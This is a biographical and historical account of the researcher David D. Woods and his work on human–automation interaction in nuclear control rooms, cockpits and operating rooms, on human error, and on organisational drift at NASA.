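# David D. Woods: career, collaborators and work in cognitive systems engineering

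## How did a Purdue psychologist come to redesign nuclear control rooms?

David D. Woods is an American researcher who studies how people and machines work together in places where mistakes can kill, such as nuclear plants, cockpits and operating rooms. He took a bachelor's degree in psychology at Canisius College in 1974, then a master's (1977) and a doctorate in cognitive psychology (1979) at Purdue University. He worked at the Westinghouse Research and Development Center in Pittsburgh from 1979 to 1988, then joined Ohio State University, where he is now professor emeritus. He helped found cognitive systems engineering and, about twenty years later, resilience engineering. Cognitive systems engineering is the study and design of people and machines as one system that does cognitive work, such as diagnosing a fault or replanning. Resilience engineering is the study of how organisations and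 systems build, keep or lose the ability to handle events they did not plan for.

Woods's doctoral work had no connection to nuclear reactors. His dissertation, *The role of context in auditory perception*, examined how the way listeners organise surrounding sounds affects whether they detect a particular one. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the year he finished it, led him to leave laboratory research.

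### What the operators at Three Mile Island could see

Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, was running at 97% power in the early morning of 28 March 1979 when one of its two condensate pumps stopped (Lochbaum, 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). The plant soon lost the flow of water that carried heat away through its steam generators, and the reactor shut down. Meanwhile, rising pressure in the cooling circuit had opened a relief valve. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

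The crew believed the valve was shut because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed the electrical command sent to the valve, not its actual position. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, with nothing to separate the important ones from the rest. No instrument measured how much water covered the reactor core, so the operators had to infer it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. That level was rising because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank. The operators concluded that the circuit was too full and throttled the emergency pumps that were refilling it, and about half the core melted.

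There were clues that the valve was open. The pipe downstream of it was hot, and pressure was rising in the tank that caught its discharge, though the gauge for that tank was on the back of the panel, out of the operators' sight. Missing instruments were therefore only part of the problem. The crew also had to put scattered readings together under stress and notice when their explanation no longer fit them, which is more a subject for psychologists than for reactor engineers. A National Academies panel later classed the accident as a "fundamental surprise", meaning a sudden discovery that one's beliefs do not match reality.

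The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded on the same lines. For its own inquiry, it commissioned a study of the control room and its operators, *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone et al., 1980). It then issued requirements to the whole industry. The aim, according to the NRC's *Task I.D*, was to give operators better information so that they could better prevent accidents or cope with them. Plants had to review their control rooms and install a new console for the main safety readings. Reactor manufacturers, including Westinghouse, suddenly needed people who knew about attention and diagnosis.

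Woods was one of the people they found. He told the story about 45 years later on a podcast hosted by John Willis, and it sounds like one he has told often. Academic jobs were scarce, so he went to Pittsburgh, where late in 1979 he walked into a room full of engineers. They introduced him as the new cognitive specialist and asked him how people had gone wrong in the accident and how computers could help next time. "Oh, I left that book back in my office," he remembers answering, knowing that no such book existed. He also recalls giving up the standard method he was trained in, experiments that test one hypothesis at a time, because a control room involved too many factors at once. Instead, he and his colleagues watched operators at work and designed things for them.

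In *Discovering Patterns in Joint Cognitive Systems at Work*, Woods and Hollnagel describe a team that spent the year after the accident observing operators as they handled simulated faults in a full-scale training simulator. One operator kept walking over to the reactor displays at the right moment, and the observers could not see what had prompted him. When asked, the operators gave only vague answers. The mechanical counters that tracked the control rods clicked as the rods moved, and this sound turned out to be the cue. Nobody had designed the clicking as a signal, and replacing the counters with a computer screen would have removed it.

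### The 1982 display test

The new console became known as the safety parameter display system. It gathered the key safety data on a single display. According to the EPRI Journal (1982), published by the American utilities' research body, the Electric Power Research Institute, an operator could use the display to locate trouble, call up more information and decide what to do.

Woods, J. A. Wise and L. F. Hanes tested two experimental versions of a safety parameter display and reported the results in 1982. One version, called Panel A, followed a concept from the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, an industry body, and the other followed Westinghouse's own concept. Westinghouse's *Evaluation of safety-parameter display concepts* describes the test, in which licensed operators retraining on a plant simulator dealt with seven simulated accident conditions. The second volume, EPRI's *Evaluation of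 safety parameter display concepts*, arranges the operators' decisions and actions into timelines.

Woods set out the findings again in April 1983 for a meeting with the regulator, and his text is enclosed with Dick (1983), *Meeting Summary, Westinghouse Report WCAP-10170, Emergency Response Facility Design and V&V Process*. He acknowledged that the test could not statistically compare crews with and without a display, because the retraining programme restricted the experimental design and crews differed too much in how they tackled the same accident. Instead, he used a model by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen to chart each crew's decisions under four headings: detecting a problem, interpreting it, acting on it, and getting feedback on the action.

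The crews were good at noticing the first failure. They had trouble later, when a second fault appeared or when one of their own actions didn't work as intended and they did not find out. Once operators had misjudged the state of the plant or made a mistake in carrying out a step, they generally did not correct the error before the exercise ended. When they did recover, usually either the instructor had stepped in or the recovery had taken a long time, up to eight minutes.

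The Westinghouse display helped at this point. In one simulated accident, a tube had ruptured in a steam generator, and the crew had isolated that generator from its water supply. An operator then started another pump to raise the level in the healthy generators, and water began to flow into the damaged one too. The supervisor noticed this on the display. In another exercise, an operator misread a gauge and reported that the damaged generator was empty, but a colleague saw from the display that it was not.

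Operators consulted the Westinghouse version 40 times, which was 63% of their consultations of either display. Of those consultations, 36 succeeded, more than 80% of all the successes. Operators consulted Panel A about two dozen times, and 15 of those consultations failed.

These figures favor Woods's employer, and his own text gives reasons for caution. Panel A refreshed its data only every 30 seconds and took 10 seconds to respond to a request, partly because of compromises in building the prototype, so the test provides little evidence of how good the underlying concept was. A consultation also counted as successful when the operator got the information he wanted, which doesn't show that the accident ended better. Dick recorded the NRC staff's preliminary view that the early testing was a sufficient basis for the design, but that the finished product might still need testing.

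They had reason to hold back, because operators in an NRC-sponsored simulator experiment in Idaho did better with the ordinary control panel alone than with one of four computer displays added. The experiment covered six kinds of plant disturbance, and the experimenters reported the result with caution. An added display also gives operators one more thing to look at. The 1982 test's diagnosis, that crews lacked feedback on their own actions, has held up better than its comparison of displays.

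### Visual momentum

Replacing a wall of gauges with computer screens created a new problem. On the old boards, every reading stayed in one place, and an operator could take in many of them with a glance across the room. A computer might hold hundreds of displays but show only a few at a time. Each time the screen changes, the operator has to work out what the new display is, find the relevant item, and relate it to the display that was just there.

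In 1984 Woods applied the term "visual momentum" to interfaces, borrowing it from film editing, where a cut between two shots can be easy or hard for viewers to follow. *Visual Momentum Redux* (2012) defines it as the extent to which an interface helps a person move between the different searches for information that the work requires. The concept applies between screens, within one screen, and within a single graphic.

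Woods proposed several ways to raise it. A "long shot", or overview, shows the whole plant in outline so that the operator can step back from detail. Perceptual landmarks, features that stay recognisable from screen to screen, show the operator where they are in the system. Overlap repeats some of the old screen's data on the new one. Spatial layout puts related things in fixed positions, so that the operator can see what they would otherwise have to remember.

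Suppose an operator's overview screen shows the reactor circuit in the middle and four steam generators around it. The water level in generator B is slowly rising, and she suspects that a broken tube is letting reactor water into it. In a design with low visual momentum, she types a page number and gets a table of forty values, with nothing left from the overview. She has to find the level, check that it belongs to B, try to remember the reactor pressure she saw ten seconds ago, and go back to look. In a design with high visual momentum, she selects generator B on the overview, and the new screen shows the same shape in the same position, but larger and with its pipes drawn in. A small map of the plant in the corner marks which part she is viewing. Reactor pressure is still displayed, beside the generator's water level, so she can see at once whether the pressure is falling as the level rises,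 without turning her attention from the leak to the computer.

The idea tells designers to increase momentum but gives them no way to measure it, so they can't use it to determine how much is enough. The problem it describes is real, though. A later study for the NRC, which drew on published work, site visits and simulator trials, found evidence that operators do worse at their main job, monitoring and controlling the plant, when finding and arranging screens takes up their attention.

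### People and machines as one system

By then Woods was making a wider argument with Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist he had worked with since 1979. Hollnagel came to it from theory. He and Morten Lind argued in a paper that technology had produced systems too complex for either control theory or human factors to handle alone. Human factors was the established study of how to fit machines to people.

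Hollnagel and Woods set out their joint position in *Cognitive systems engineering: New wine in new bottles*, a 1983 journal article that the same journal reprinted in 1999. They wrote that earlier work on people and machines dealt mainly with the physical and physiological level, such as whether an operator can reach the switch, read the dial or stay awake. It also treated the human and the machine as separable components. They proposed to start from the cognitive system, an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and change what it does. An operator has a mental model of the machine, and they added that the machine also contains an image of the operator, in the sense that its design embodies assumptions about what the user knows, wants and will do next. The designer's job is to make that image fit how real users think, as well as their reach and eyesight.

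A designer can make every screen legible to its user and still divide the work badly, so that the person gets the alarms but no means to make sense of them. The unit to study and design is therefore the joint cognitive system, meaning the people and machines that do a piece of cognitive work together. In the 2011 handbook entry *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, Baxter explains that one person alone is a cognitive system but not a joint one, while a person using a tool and a group of two or more people are both joint cognitive systems.

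Others were working on the same problems, and Rasmussen had been doing so for longer than Woods. Woods had used Rasmussen's 1979 model to analyse the display test, and European researchers had studied operators and control rooms for a decade before Three Mile Island. In the United States, Donald Norman was developing what he called cognitive engineering. According to *Engineering cognitive systems* (2017), Norman wanted systems that were pleasant, even fun, to use, whereas Rasmussen was thinking of accidents such as Three Mile Island and Bhopal. Woods and Hollnagel's aims were much closer to Rasmussen's. Rayo, Cooke and colleagues (2023) marked the anniversary of the 1983 paper with a panel that included Woods. In *Cognitive Systems Engineering at 40, Part I*, they called the paper only "arguably" the beginning of the field, and that seems right.

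Two books developed the argument two decades later. *Joint Cognitive Systems: Foundations of Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2005), written mainly by Hollnagel, covers the theory. *Joint Cognitive Systems: Patterns in Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2006), led by Woods, presents cases. Bade (2008), in *Cognitive systems*, reviewed both for librarians and found them directly useful. The first book redefines a cognitive system as one that can modify its behaviour based on experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends", which means staying in control when events push towards disorder.

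It also distinguishes two relations a person can have to a tool. In an embodiment relation, the tool extends the person's own abilities, as a good instrument does for a pilot. In a hermeneutic relation, the tool stands between the person and the world and interprets the world for them, so the operator ends up knowing the display rather than the plant. Hollnagel and Woods wanted designers to aim for embodiment and warned that sophisticated computers tend to push towards the hermeneutic relation. They were equally wary of "user-friendly" menus, which make work easier in the situations the designer foresaw and hard or impossible in any other. The second book states the point about shared work as a law: "It's not cooperation, if either you do it all or I do it all."

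Such broad definitions have drawbacks. By Baxter's account, most living things, some machines and whole organisations count as cognitive systems, and the boundary of a joint system depends on what the analyst wants to find out, so two competent analysts could draw it differently around the same control room and make different recommendations. The approach has also not replaced the widely shared habit of treating people as parts of a work system, as it set out to do. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) were still arguing against that habit in *The ironies of human factors*, more than forty years after the 1983 paper.

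### The technician and the expert system

The idea faced a severe test in the 1980s. Woods remembers an "AI gold rush" in Pittsburgh in those years, when everyone thought an AI program would solve whatever problem they had. The main commercial product was the expert system, a program that reasons from rules taken from human specialists. In his 1985 paper *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods criticized the design of a typical expert system, in which the program decides which data it needs, the user fetches them, and the program delivers a diagnosis that the user accepts or rejects. He observed that designers talked of fitting the machine to the user but had made the user an interface between the machine and its environment.

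He saw several problems with this. The user is responsible for a bad diagnosis but in practice can only accept or reject what the program offers. Some users will come to reject everything, and others will stop overruling the program because the consequences of being wrong are too serious. Catching a bad answer takes expertise, which people lose when they stop practising it. A user who guards against errors by working out the whole problem independently gains little from the machine.

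A machine that is usually right can also be a poor partner for purely statistical reasons. Woods had analysed this with Robert Sorkin, treating an automatic monitor and a human as two decision makers in a row. Performance at each stage depends on sensitivity, which is how well it separates real faults from normal running, and on the criterion, which is how much evidence it needs to report a fault. Suppose one check in a hundred involves a real fault, and an alarm catches 99% of the faults but also sounds in 10% of the normal cases. In 10,000 checks it sounds 99 times for a real fault and 990 times for nothing, so only one alarm in eleven is genuine. A busy operator will soon learn to ignore it, even though the detector is excellent. Woods and Sorkin found that the value of such evidence falls quickly when the machine is biased towards or against reporting a fault, however sensitive it is.

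For a better model of advice, Woods cited studies by James Alty and Mike Coombs of computer users who went to an advisory service for help. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser asked for particular facts, thought it over and announced a solution, often to a slightly different problem from the one the user had. In the good ones, the adviser and user shared control and identified the problem together. On this view, a useful program would criticise the user's plan, warn of side effects, or display the situation in a way that helped the user understand it better. Woods did not oppose automation as such, and he wrote that an automated system is a viable answer if the problem is a dangerous workplace.

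Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) followed with a field study, *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, of technicians of varying experience who diagnosed faults in electromechanical equipment using an expert system of the kind Woods had criticised. The program directed the search, and the technicians took the measurements and carried out its instructions. The designers expected each answer to lead to the next instruction until the fault was found. In practice, cases repeatedly left that path because an instruction was ambiguous, a technician made a slip in carrying it out, the equipment was in an unusual condition, or the fault lay outside what the rules covered.

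The program could not recover once it went off track, so the technician had to get it back on track. Technicians who carried out each instruction and waited for the next tended to follow the program further into the wrong part of the machine. Those who recovered had their own idea of how the equipment worked and what might be wrong with it. They checked each instruction against that idea and intervened when the two conflicted.

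Woods and his colleagues came to call this weakness brittleness, meaning that a system's performance falls rapidly when it meets a situation at or beyond the limits it was built for. He later said the same of all systems, including human organisations. The 1987 study covered only one program, of a type that has since gone out of fashion, and does not show how often other machines fail in this way. It did show that the program worked best for technicians who knew the equipment well, although its designers had built it for users who would need little such knowledge.

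## What did Woods and his Ohio State colleagues find in cockpits and operating rooms?

The 1987 field study covered technicians using a single diagnostic program. After moving to Ohio State in 1988, Woods could find out whether the same trouble appeared among better-trained people using better machines. He ran the university's Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory, and NASA's Ames Research Center supported its work on airliners.

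Woods described the laboratory's approach in the opening essay of a NASA report by Sarter and Woods (1993), *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. He wanted to study experienced people using their real equipment, because tools change how people think about a problem. Psychologists usually studied problem solving by people who had no tools, not even pencil and paper. His team first collected incidents and watched people at work, then built simulated episodes around the kinds of trouble they had found. Besides a realistic simulator, each episode needed planned events that would reveal what the person understood. Such studies are good at showing how a failure happens but not how often, because the researchers choose the events and few people take part.

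Three collaborators shaped this work. Nadine Sarter had psychology degrees from Hamburg and had worked in human factors in Germany for several years. She earned her doctorate under Woods in 1994 and did the main pilot studies with him. Sidney Dekker, a Dutch psychologist, earned his doctorate at Ohio State in 1996 and worked with Woods on air traffic control and later on accidents and automation. Richard Cook, already a physician and formerly a computer systems analyst, trained in anaesthesiology at Ohio State until 1994 rather than taking a doctorate there. He could follow both the patient and the software during an operation, and he later pursued the same interests at software companies.

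### Pilots and the flight management system

By the late 1980s many airliners had a flight management system, a computer that can fly most of a route. Pilots can type in a whole route, or turn knobs on a separate panel to set one target at a time, such as a new altitude. The system has many modes, which are different rules for controlling the aircraft. Pilots of the Boeing 737-300 had at least five ways to change altitude.

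The psychologist Earl Wiener had already surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757. About 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. To find out what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, asking for detailed examples. They published the results in 1992. Of the 135 pilots who replied, about two thirds said the automation still surprised them, and 45% said it had modes or features they didn't understand.

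Only 15% of the pilots answered, and those with a story to tell may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages are weak evidence about all pilots. The stories are more useful. Pilots sent 54 reports of trouble entering data, largely because the airline was flying three slightly different versions of the software. They sent 38 about how the system calculated a descent and 28 about mode changes that nobody had commanded. Air traffic control told one crew to level off below their planned cruising height. They did not update the height in the computer, so the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down. Its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the crew worked out why. When they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path.

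Sarter also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 over fifteen simulator sessions. They picked up routine operations quickly but still struggled with unusual situations in the later sessions, because they had learned recipes for operating the system without understanding how its parts affected one another.

Sarter and Woods designed their next experiment, published in 1994, to expose those gaps. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience of the aircraft and six were finishing their training. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller. They put problems into the flight and asked the pilots questions during quiet periods.

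Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed, the autothrottle, which sets engine power, is still pushing the throttles towards takeoff thrust. If a pilot pulls them back without switching off the autothrottle, it will push them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left that step out. Of the four who included it, one thought it was just standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

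Seven pilots also did not know any way to get out of the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's radio beams, which they would need to do at once if a controller turned them away from another aircraft. When the beam that guides the descent failed, its indicator disappeared from the main display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice although they were looking straight at the display. In the debriefing, one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

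The takeoff result is limited because the pilots were answering a question, and a real crew might have felt the throttles move. But most of these trained airline pilots made the same omission, which is hard to explain as the carelessness of a few people.

Other researchers found similar gaps. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (1995), Johnson and Pritchett had 12 airline pilots fly simulated landing approaches at MIT by setting an angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly switched the autopilot to a mode that controls the rate of descent instead, and the aircraft sank too fast. Ten of the pilots did not catch the problem before they were well off the correct path. In a later study, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected events. The share of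 complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the event, so pilots understand some parts of the automation much better than others.

The early work all concerned cockpits built on a similar philosophy, so Sarter and Woods turned to the Airbus A320 to see whether a more advanced design avoided the same problems. Their 1997 paper *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* collected surprises that A320 pilots had experienced in service. In a second paper with the same main title, published in 2000, they tested A320 pilots in a full simulated flight. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. Pilots also seemed to have more chances to step in late, or not at all, when the aircraft was doing something they did not want. Sarter and Woods suggested this might be because the A320's automation did more by itself and its parts were more tightly linked.

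### One mode error, step by step

Sarter and Woods used the accident of an Indian Airlines A320 approaching Bangalore on 14 February 1990 to show how this kind of error develops.

1. The crew had set a target altitude. When the aircraft came within 200 feet of it, the automation switched by itself to a mode for levelling off.
2. A pilot then selected a lower altitude. In most circumstances that only changes the target. During the levelling-off phase, it also put the aircraft into a mode called "open descent".
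3. In open descent, the engines go to idle and the automation holds the chosen speed by lowering the nose. It also ignores any altitude limits programmed earlier.
4. The new mode appeared on the display, but the pilots had no reason to expect a change and seem to have missed it. The aircraft kept its speed and sank quickly.
5. The crew realised what had happened about ten seconds before impact. Jet engines take several seconds to build up power from idle, and the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway. The crash killed 92 people.

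Sarter and Woods cite a trade-magazine report whose headline says that the crew "improperly configured the aircraft". That is true, but it omits that the same turn of a knob did different things depending on a condition the crew had to remember and check.

Most automation surprises do not end in an accident. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) wrote that the risk is highest when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the crew incompletely understands how it works, and the displays give little warning of what it will do next. Crews usually discover the problem from the aircraft's movement, such as a climb through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they may have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter acknowledged that new cockpit technology had improved safety and that accidents of this type were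 rare. They left open whether these accidents were a growing share of the remaining risk.

The findings reached regulators. Woods served on a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) team that reported in 1996 on crews and modern cockpits. According to the journalist David Learmount, the report said that pilots "too frequently had limited understanding" of what the automation could do and how it behaved, and criticised their training and the lack of regulatory guidance on cockpit design. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quoted a joint FAA and industry working group that saw major improvements over the previous decade but found that crews were still having difficulty using the systems.

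### A new monitor for heart surgery

Cook and Woods found much the same thing in hospitals. For *Adapting to New Technology in the Operating Room* (1996), they watched anaesthetists start to use a new computerised system for monitoring patients during heart operations. They tracked what the doctors did with it alongside what was happening to the patient.

The old equipment was a set of separate devices, each showing its own reading in its own place. The new system put everything on one screen, with windows and menus that let doctors choose how to see the data. This meant they had to remember how the menus worked, call up the right window, and clear away any that covered a reading they needed. Woods had described the same problem in nuclear control rooms. During surgery, it was most troublesome at the busiest and most dangerous moments.

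Woods and Sarter called the general pattern the escalation principle. When a situation gets worse, people need more information and have to talk to each other more, so they also have to use the computer more. Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for machines that save effort in quiet periods but require it in a crisis.

The anaesthetists changed the system by setting up one fixed screen arrangement before the operation and leaving it alone, which gave them back something like the old row of instruments. Cook and Woods called this system tailoring. The anaesthetists also changed their own routines, for example by doing their computer work before the demanding stages of the operation began, which Cook and Woods called task tailoring.

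These adaptations make the machine look better than it is. Designers see doctors using it successfully and may not learn that the doctors have avoided most of its features. The workarounds may also fail in a case nobody planned for. The study followed one device and did not measure patient outcomes. It is useful because it shows in detail how skilled people compensate for a design's flaws, which cannot be seen in a count of accidents.

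### Behind "human error"

An official inquiry into any of these events might well have ended with a finding of human error. In *Behind Human Error* (1994), Woods, Leila Johannesen, Cook and Sarter argued that an inquiry should start with that finding. In their view, "error" is a judgement people make after the event, and it does not explain why the action made sense to a trained person at the time. Dekker joined them for the second edition in 2010.

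They distinguish the "sharp end" of a system from its "blunt end". Pilots, nurses and control-room operators are at the sharp end, in direct contact with the danger. Managers, regulators and designers are at the blunt end, where they decide on the equipment, staffing, rules and deadlines. In their chapter *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook observe that the search for causes tends to stop once investigators find someone at the sharp end who could have acted differently. The book asks investigators to find out what that person knew, where their attention was, and which goals were in conflict. An anaesthetist may be under pressure both to delay an operation for more tests and to keep the day's list moving. Colleagues will praise the decision to go ahead or call it reckless depending on whether the patient survives.

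Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that people should have seen it coming. Robert Caplan and colleagues demonstrated a closely related effect in 1991 by asking 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in real cases of injury. They prepared two versions of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed the injury from temporary to permanent, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

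One objection is that this reasoning could excuse everyone, since managers and designers also work under pressures that somebody else created. Some people are reckless, and victims are entitled to know who was responsible. The book does not fully settle how to assign responsibility, but it makes a strong case about prevention. If an airline had dismissed one of the 16 pilots who left the autothrottle on, it would still have had the other 15, while better training or a better display could help them all.

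Analysts attribute roughly 70% to 75% of aviation mishaps to breakdowns in human performance. Woods and Sarter argued that this figure is a reason to study how people and equipment work together. They disagreed with some readers' conclusion that the remedy is to remove the human, because the figure doesn't measure how many accidents people prevented.

### A Tale of Two Stories

Woods and Cook took this argument into medicine when a few notorious cases dominated public discussion. In one, Betsy Lehman, a health reporter for the *Boston Globe*, died in 1994 after an overdose of chemotherapy at a leading cancer hospital. Woods was a founding board member of the National Patient Safety Foundation, according to a biography published by AGCI, and Cook helped organise a workshop for it in Chicago in 1997. Cook, Woods and Charlotte Miller wrote up the workshop's results in 1998 as *A Tale of Two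 Stories*.

Newspapers and disciplinary boards usually tell the "first story" of an accident, in which a patient suffers because somebody made a mistake. The "second story" describes the conditions that made the mistake likely and how staff normally stop it from causing harm. The report used examples from surgery, blood transfusion and drug infusion pumps to show that researchers could find second stories if they looked for them. It gave doctors and hospital managers an alternative to finding someone to blame. It came out a year before *To Err Is Human*, the Institute of Medicine's report on deaths from medical error, made patient safety a national issue in the United States.

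Cook, Marta Render and Woods developed the idea in a short article in the *BMJ* in 2000. They wrote that care is full of gaps, such as shift changes and transfers between wards, and that staff bridge most of them without anybody noticing. A hospital that reorganises without knowing how staff do this may stop them from doing it.

The report's effect on the vocabulary of patient safety is clearer than its effect on hospitals. Robert Wears and Kathleen Sutcliffe argued in *Still Not Safe* (2019) that doctors and managers took over the patient safety movement and sidelined safety researchers like Cook and Woods.

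### The dispute over levels of automation

If people and machines fail together, designers need a way to decide how to combine them. The oldest method dates from 1951, when a group led by Paul Fitts, then at Ohio State, listed what people and machines each do better. People were better at improvising and judgement, for example, and machines at speed and repetition. A designer could then give each task to whichever was better at it.

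A later method used a scale of ten levels of automation, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978. The levels ran from a person doing everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined this by dividing work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so that a designer could set a different level for each. They told designers to check every choice first for its likely effects on people, including their workload and whether they would lose their skills, and then for the machine's reliability and the consequences of a bad decision.

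Dekker and Woods criticized both methods in 2002 in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that the methods assume a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work, an assumption that critics call the substitution myth. A flight management system takes over some of the steering, but it also gives pilots new work, such as programming it, watching it and working out what it will do next. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to start by asking how people and machines could get along together, rather than by dividing up the tasks.

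In a 1999 study, Woods and his colleagues examined a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. Controllers who stepped in early would have little evidence of a problem, but if they waited for the evidence, they might have too little time to act. On a scale of automation, the system would still look like a sensible middle level.

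Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that Dekker and Woods had misdescribed their model, and they had a good case on the main charge. They had written plainly in their 2000 paper that automation changes human work, often in ways its designers do not expect. They also defended three concepts that Dekker and his co-authors had dismissed as folk psychology: mental workload, trust in automation, and situation awareness, which roughly means knowing what is going on around you. They pointed to a large body of experiments that measured all three.

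Woods's earlier work complicates his side of the dispute. In 1993 he and Sarter described the autopilot's "levels of automation" and found that pilots had the most trouble when moving between them. They were already wary of situation awareness, which they regarded as "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities", but they used the term and had designed an experiment to measure part of what it covers.

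Later evidence supports each side on a different point. Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 and found that more automation generally improved routine performance, but that people coped worse when it failed, especially if the machine had been choosing the actions. A scale that helps predict such an effect has some scientific value. Practitioners also found it useful, and the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human factors design standard, includes a table of levels. For the other side, Robert de Boer and Dekker surveyed airline pilots to test two accounts of automation surprise in *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017). The answers fitted an account based on how crews and machines make sense of events together, although Dekker was not neutral on the question.

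Dekker and Woods were right that a level of automation does not specify a design. Two autopilots could be at the same level on the scale even if one showed the crew what it was about to do and the other changed mode with only a small sign on a display. But they wrongly treated the scale's developers as people who had never thought about how automation changes people's work.

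## How did accident investigation lead Woods to resilience engineering, and what public roles and honours followed?

Woods had studied pilots, anaesthetists and reactor operators, who all worked directly with hazards. Between 1999 and 2003 NASA lost several spacecraft and a shuttle crew, and managers had made many of the decisions that contributed to these losses months or years earlier. Woods began to ask how a whole organisation could become less safe without noticing.

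### The Mars failures and Columbia

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999. On 3 December it lost the Mars Polar Lander and two small probes travelling with it. The orbiter flew too low into the Martian atmosphere because its maker, Lockheed Martin, had supplied navigation data in English units when the specification called for metric. According to the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), which NASA set up to review the losses, the navigators saw odd readings during the flight but did not investigate them enough to find the cause. The lander's legs probably triggered a false touchdown signal as they unfolded, which made the software shut down the engines in mid-air. A ground test had missed the fault because the sensors were wired incorrectly, and nobody repeated it with the correct wiring.

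NASA then ran its missions under a policy of "faster, better, cheaper". The review team explained that under this policy the two Mars craft had a fixed launch date, rocket, set of scientific instruments and budget, so managers who ran short could only use up their margins and take more risk. The orbiter and lander together cost about $190 million, while Mars Pathfinder, a single lander with a small rover, had cost about $200 million. The team judged that the pair was underfunded by at least 30%. NASA headquarters thought its laboratory had accepted the terms, while the laboratory's managers thought no increase was possible.

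In its *Report on Project Management in NASA* (2000), the Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board concluded that some projects had cut costs and schedules until the risk was unacceptable. Pathfinder, however, succeeded under the same policy, with adequate margins and an experienced manager.

The shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew. Foam had struck its left wing during the launch sixteen days earlier. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced part of the cause to the 1990s, when NASA could not get budget increases but kept its ambitious plans. Its synopsis, published by Spaceflight Now, calls the shuttle programme's management practices "as much a cause of the accident as the foam". The accident became a standard lesson well beyond spaceflight. For example, in *Self evaluation tool*, Jones, Frank and colleagues (2020) based a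 set of questions for chemical companies on it.

Woods advised the board during its investigation. *"Hindsight Bias" Could Hide Real Lessons Of Columbia Accident Report, Expert Says* (2003), a press release from Ohio State University, describes his input as technical advice on decision-making, organisational factors and hindsight bias. Chapter 7 of the board's report cites his research on error. Woods later wrote only that his input "seemed consistent with" the direction the board was taking, so it is hard to credit him with any particular recommendation.

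### How safety margins wear away

Woods gave his own explanation on 29 October 2003 at a Senate hearing chaired by John McCain. The printed record is the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *The Future of NASA* (2016). He distinguished acute goals, such as a launch date, from chronic goals, such as safety. Missing a launch date has immediate and visible consequences, but skipping a cross-check usually has none, so people working hard under pressure skip some checks. When the flight goes well, managers take the success as evidence that they are safe, and the next schedule starts with a smaller safety margin.

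Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights, and they had returned safely. NASA came to treat the damage as a question of how long repairs would delay the next flight, rather than as a danger to the crew. After the strike on Columbia, no person or office knew everything NASA had learned about it. The people analysing the strike could not reach a definite answer, and their managers still saw foam as a scheduling matter. Some staff used what looked like technical analysis to justify conclusions they had already reached.

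This drift was the first of five patterns in the testimony. The others were confidence based on past success, fragmented problem solving, failure to revise an assessment as evidence arrived, and breakdowns between organisational units. Woods had first studied the failure to revise assessments more than twenty years earlier, in nuclear emergencies. He also warned that readers of the Columbia report would protect themselves by listing how their own organisations were different, a habit he called "distancing through differencing".

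His main practical point was the paradox that "safety investments are most important when least affordable". Managers have the least money and time to investigate doubtful readings when cuts have made those readings more dangerous. In slides for his later talk *Resilience is a Verb* (2022), Woods links the 1999 losses and Columbia as signs of a system that was growing more brittle.

The explanation fits both cases well, but Woods reached it by studying past failures, and he did not know how many organisations had cut budgets for years without an accident. The Mars review helps because it compared three successful missions with three failed ones. Its results support the narrower claim that pressure does harm by using up margins, and that good managers can sometimes prevent this.

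Woods asked Congress for a new safety organisation at NASA that would be independent, involved in everyday decisions, and informed about how work was really going. He wanted Congress to fund it directly and to choose the people its leaders would answer to. Without money and expertise of its own, he said, a safety office has only "cold water and an empty gun". It can stop a project by raising doubts but cannot help engineers resolve them.

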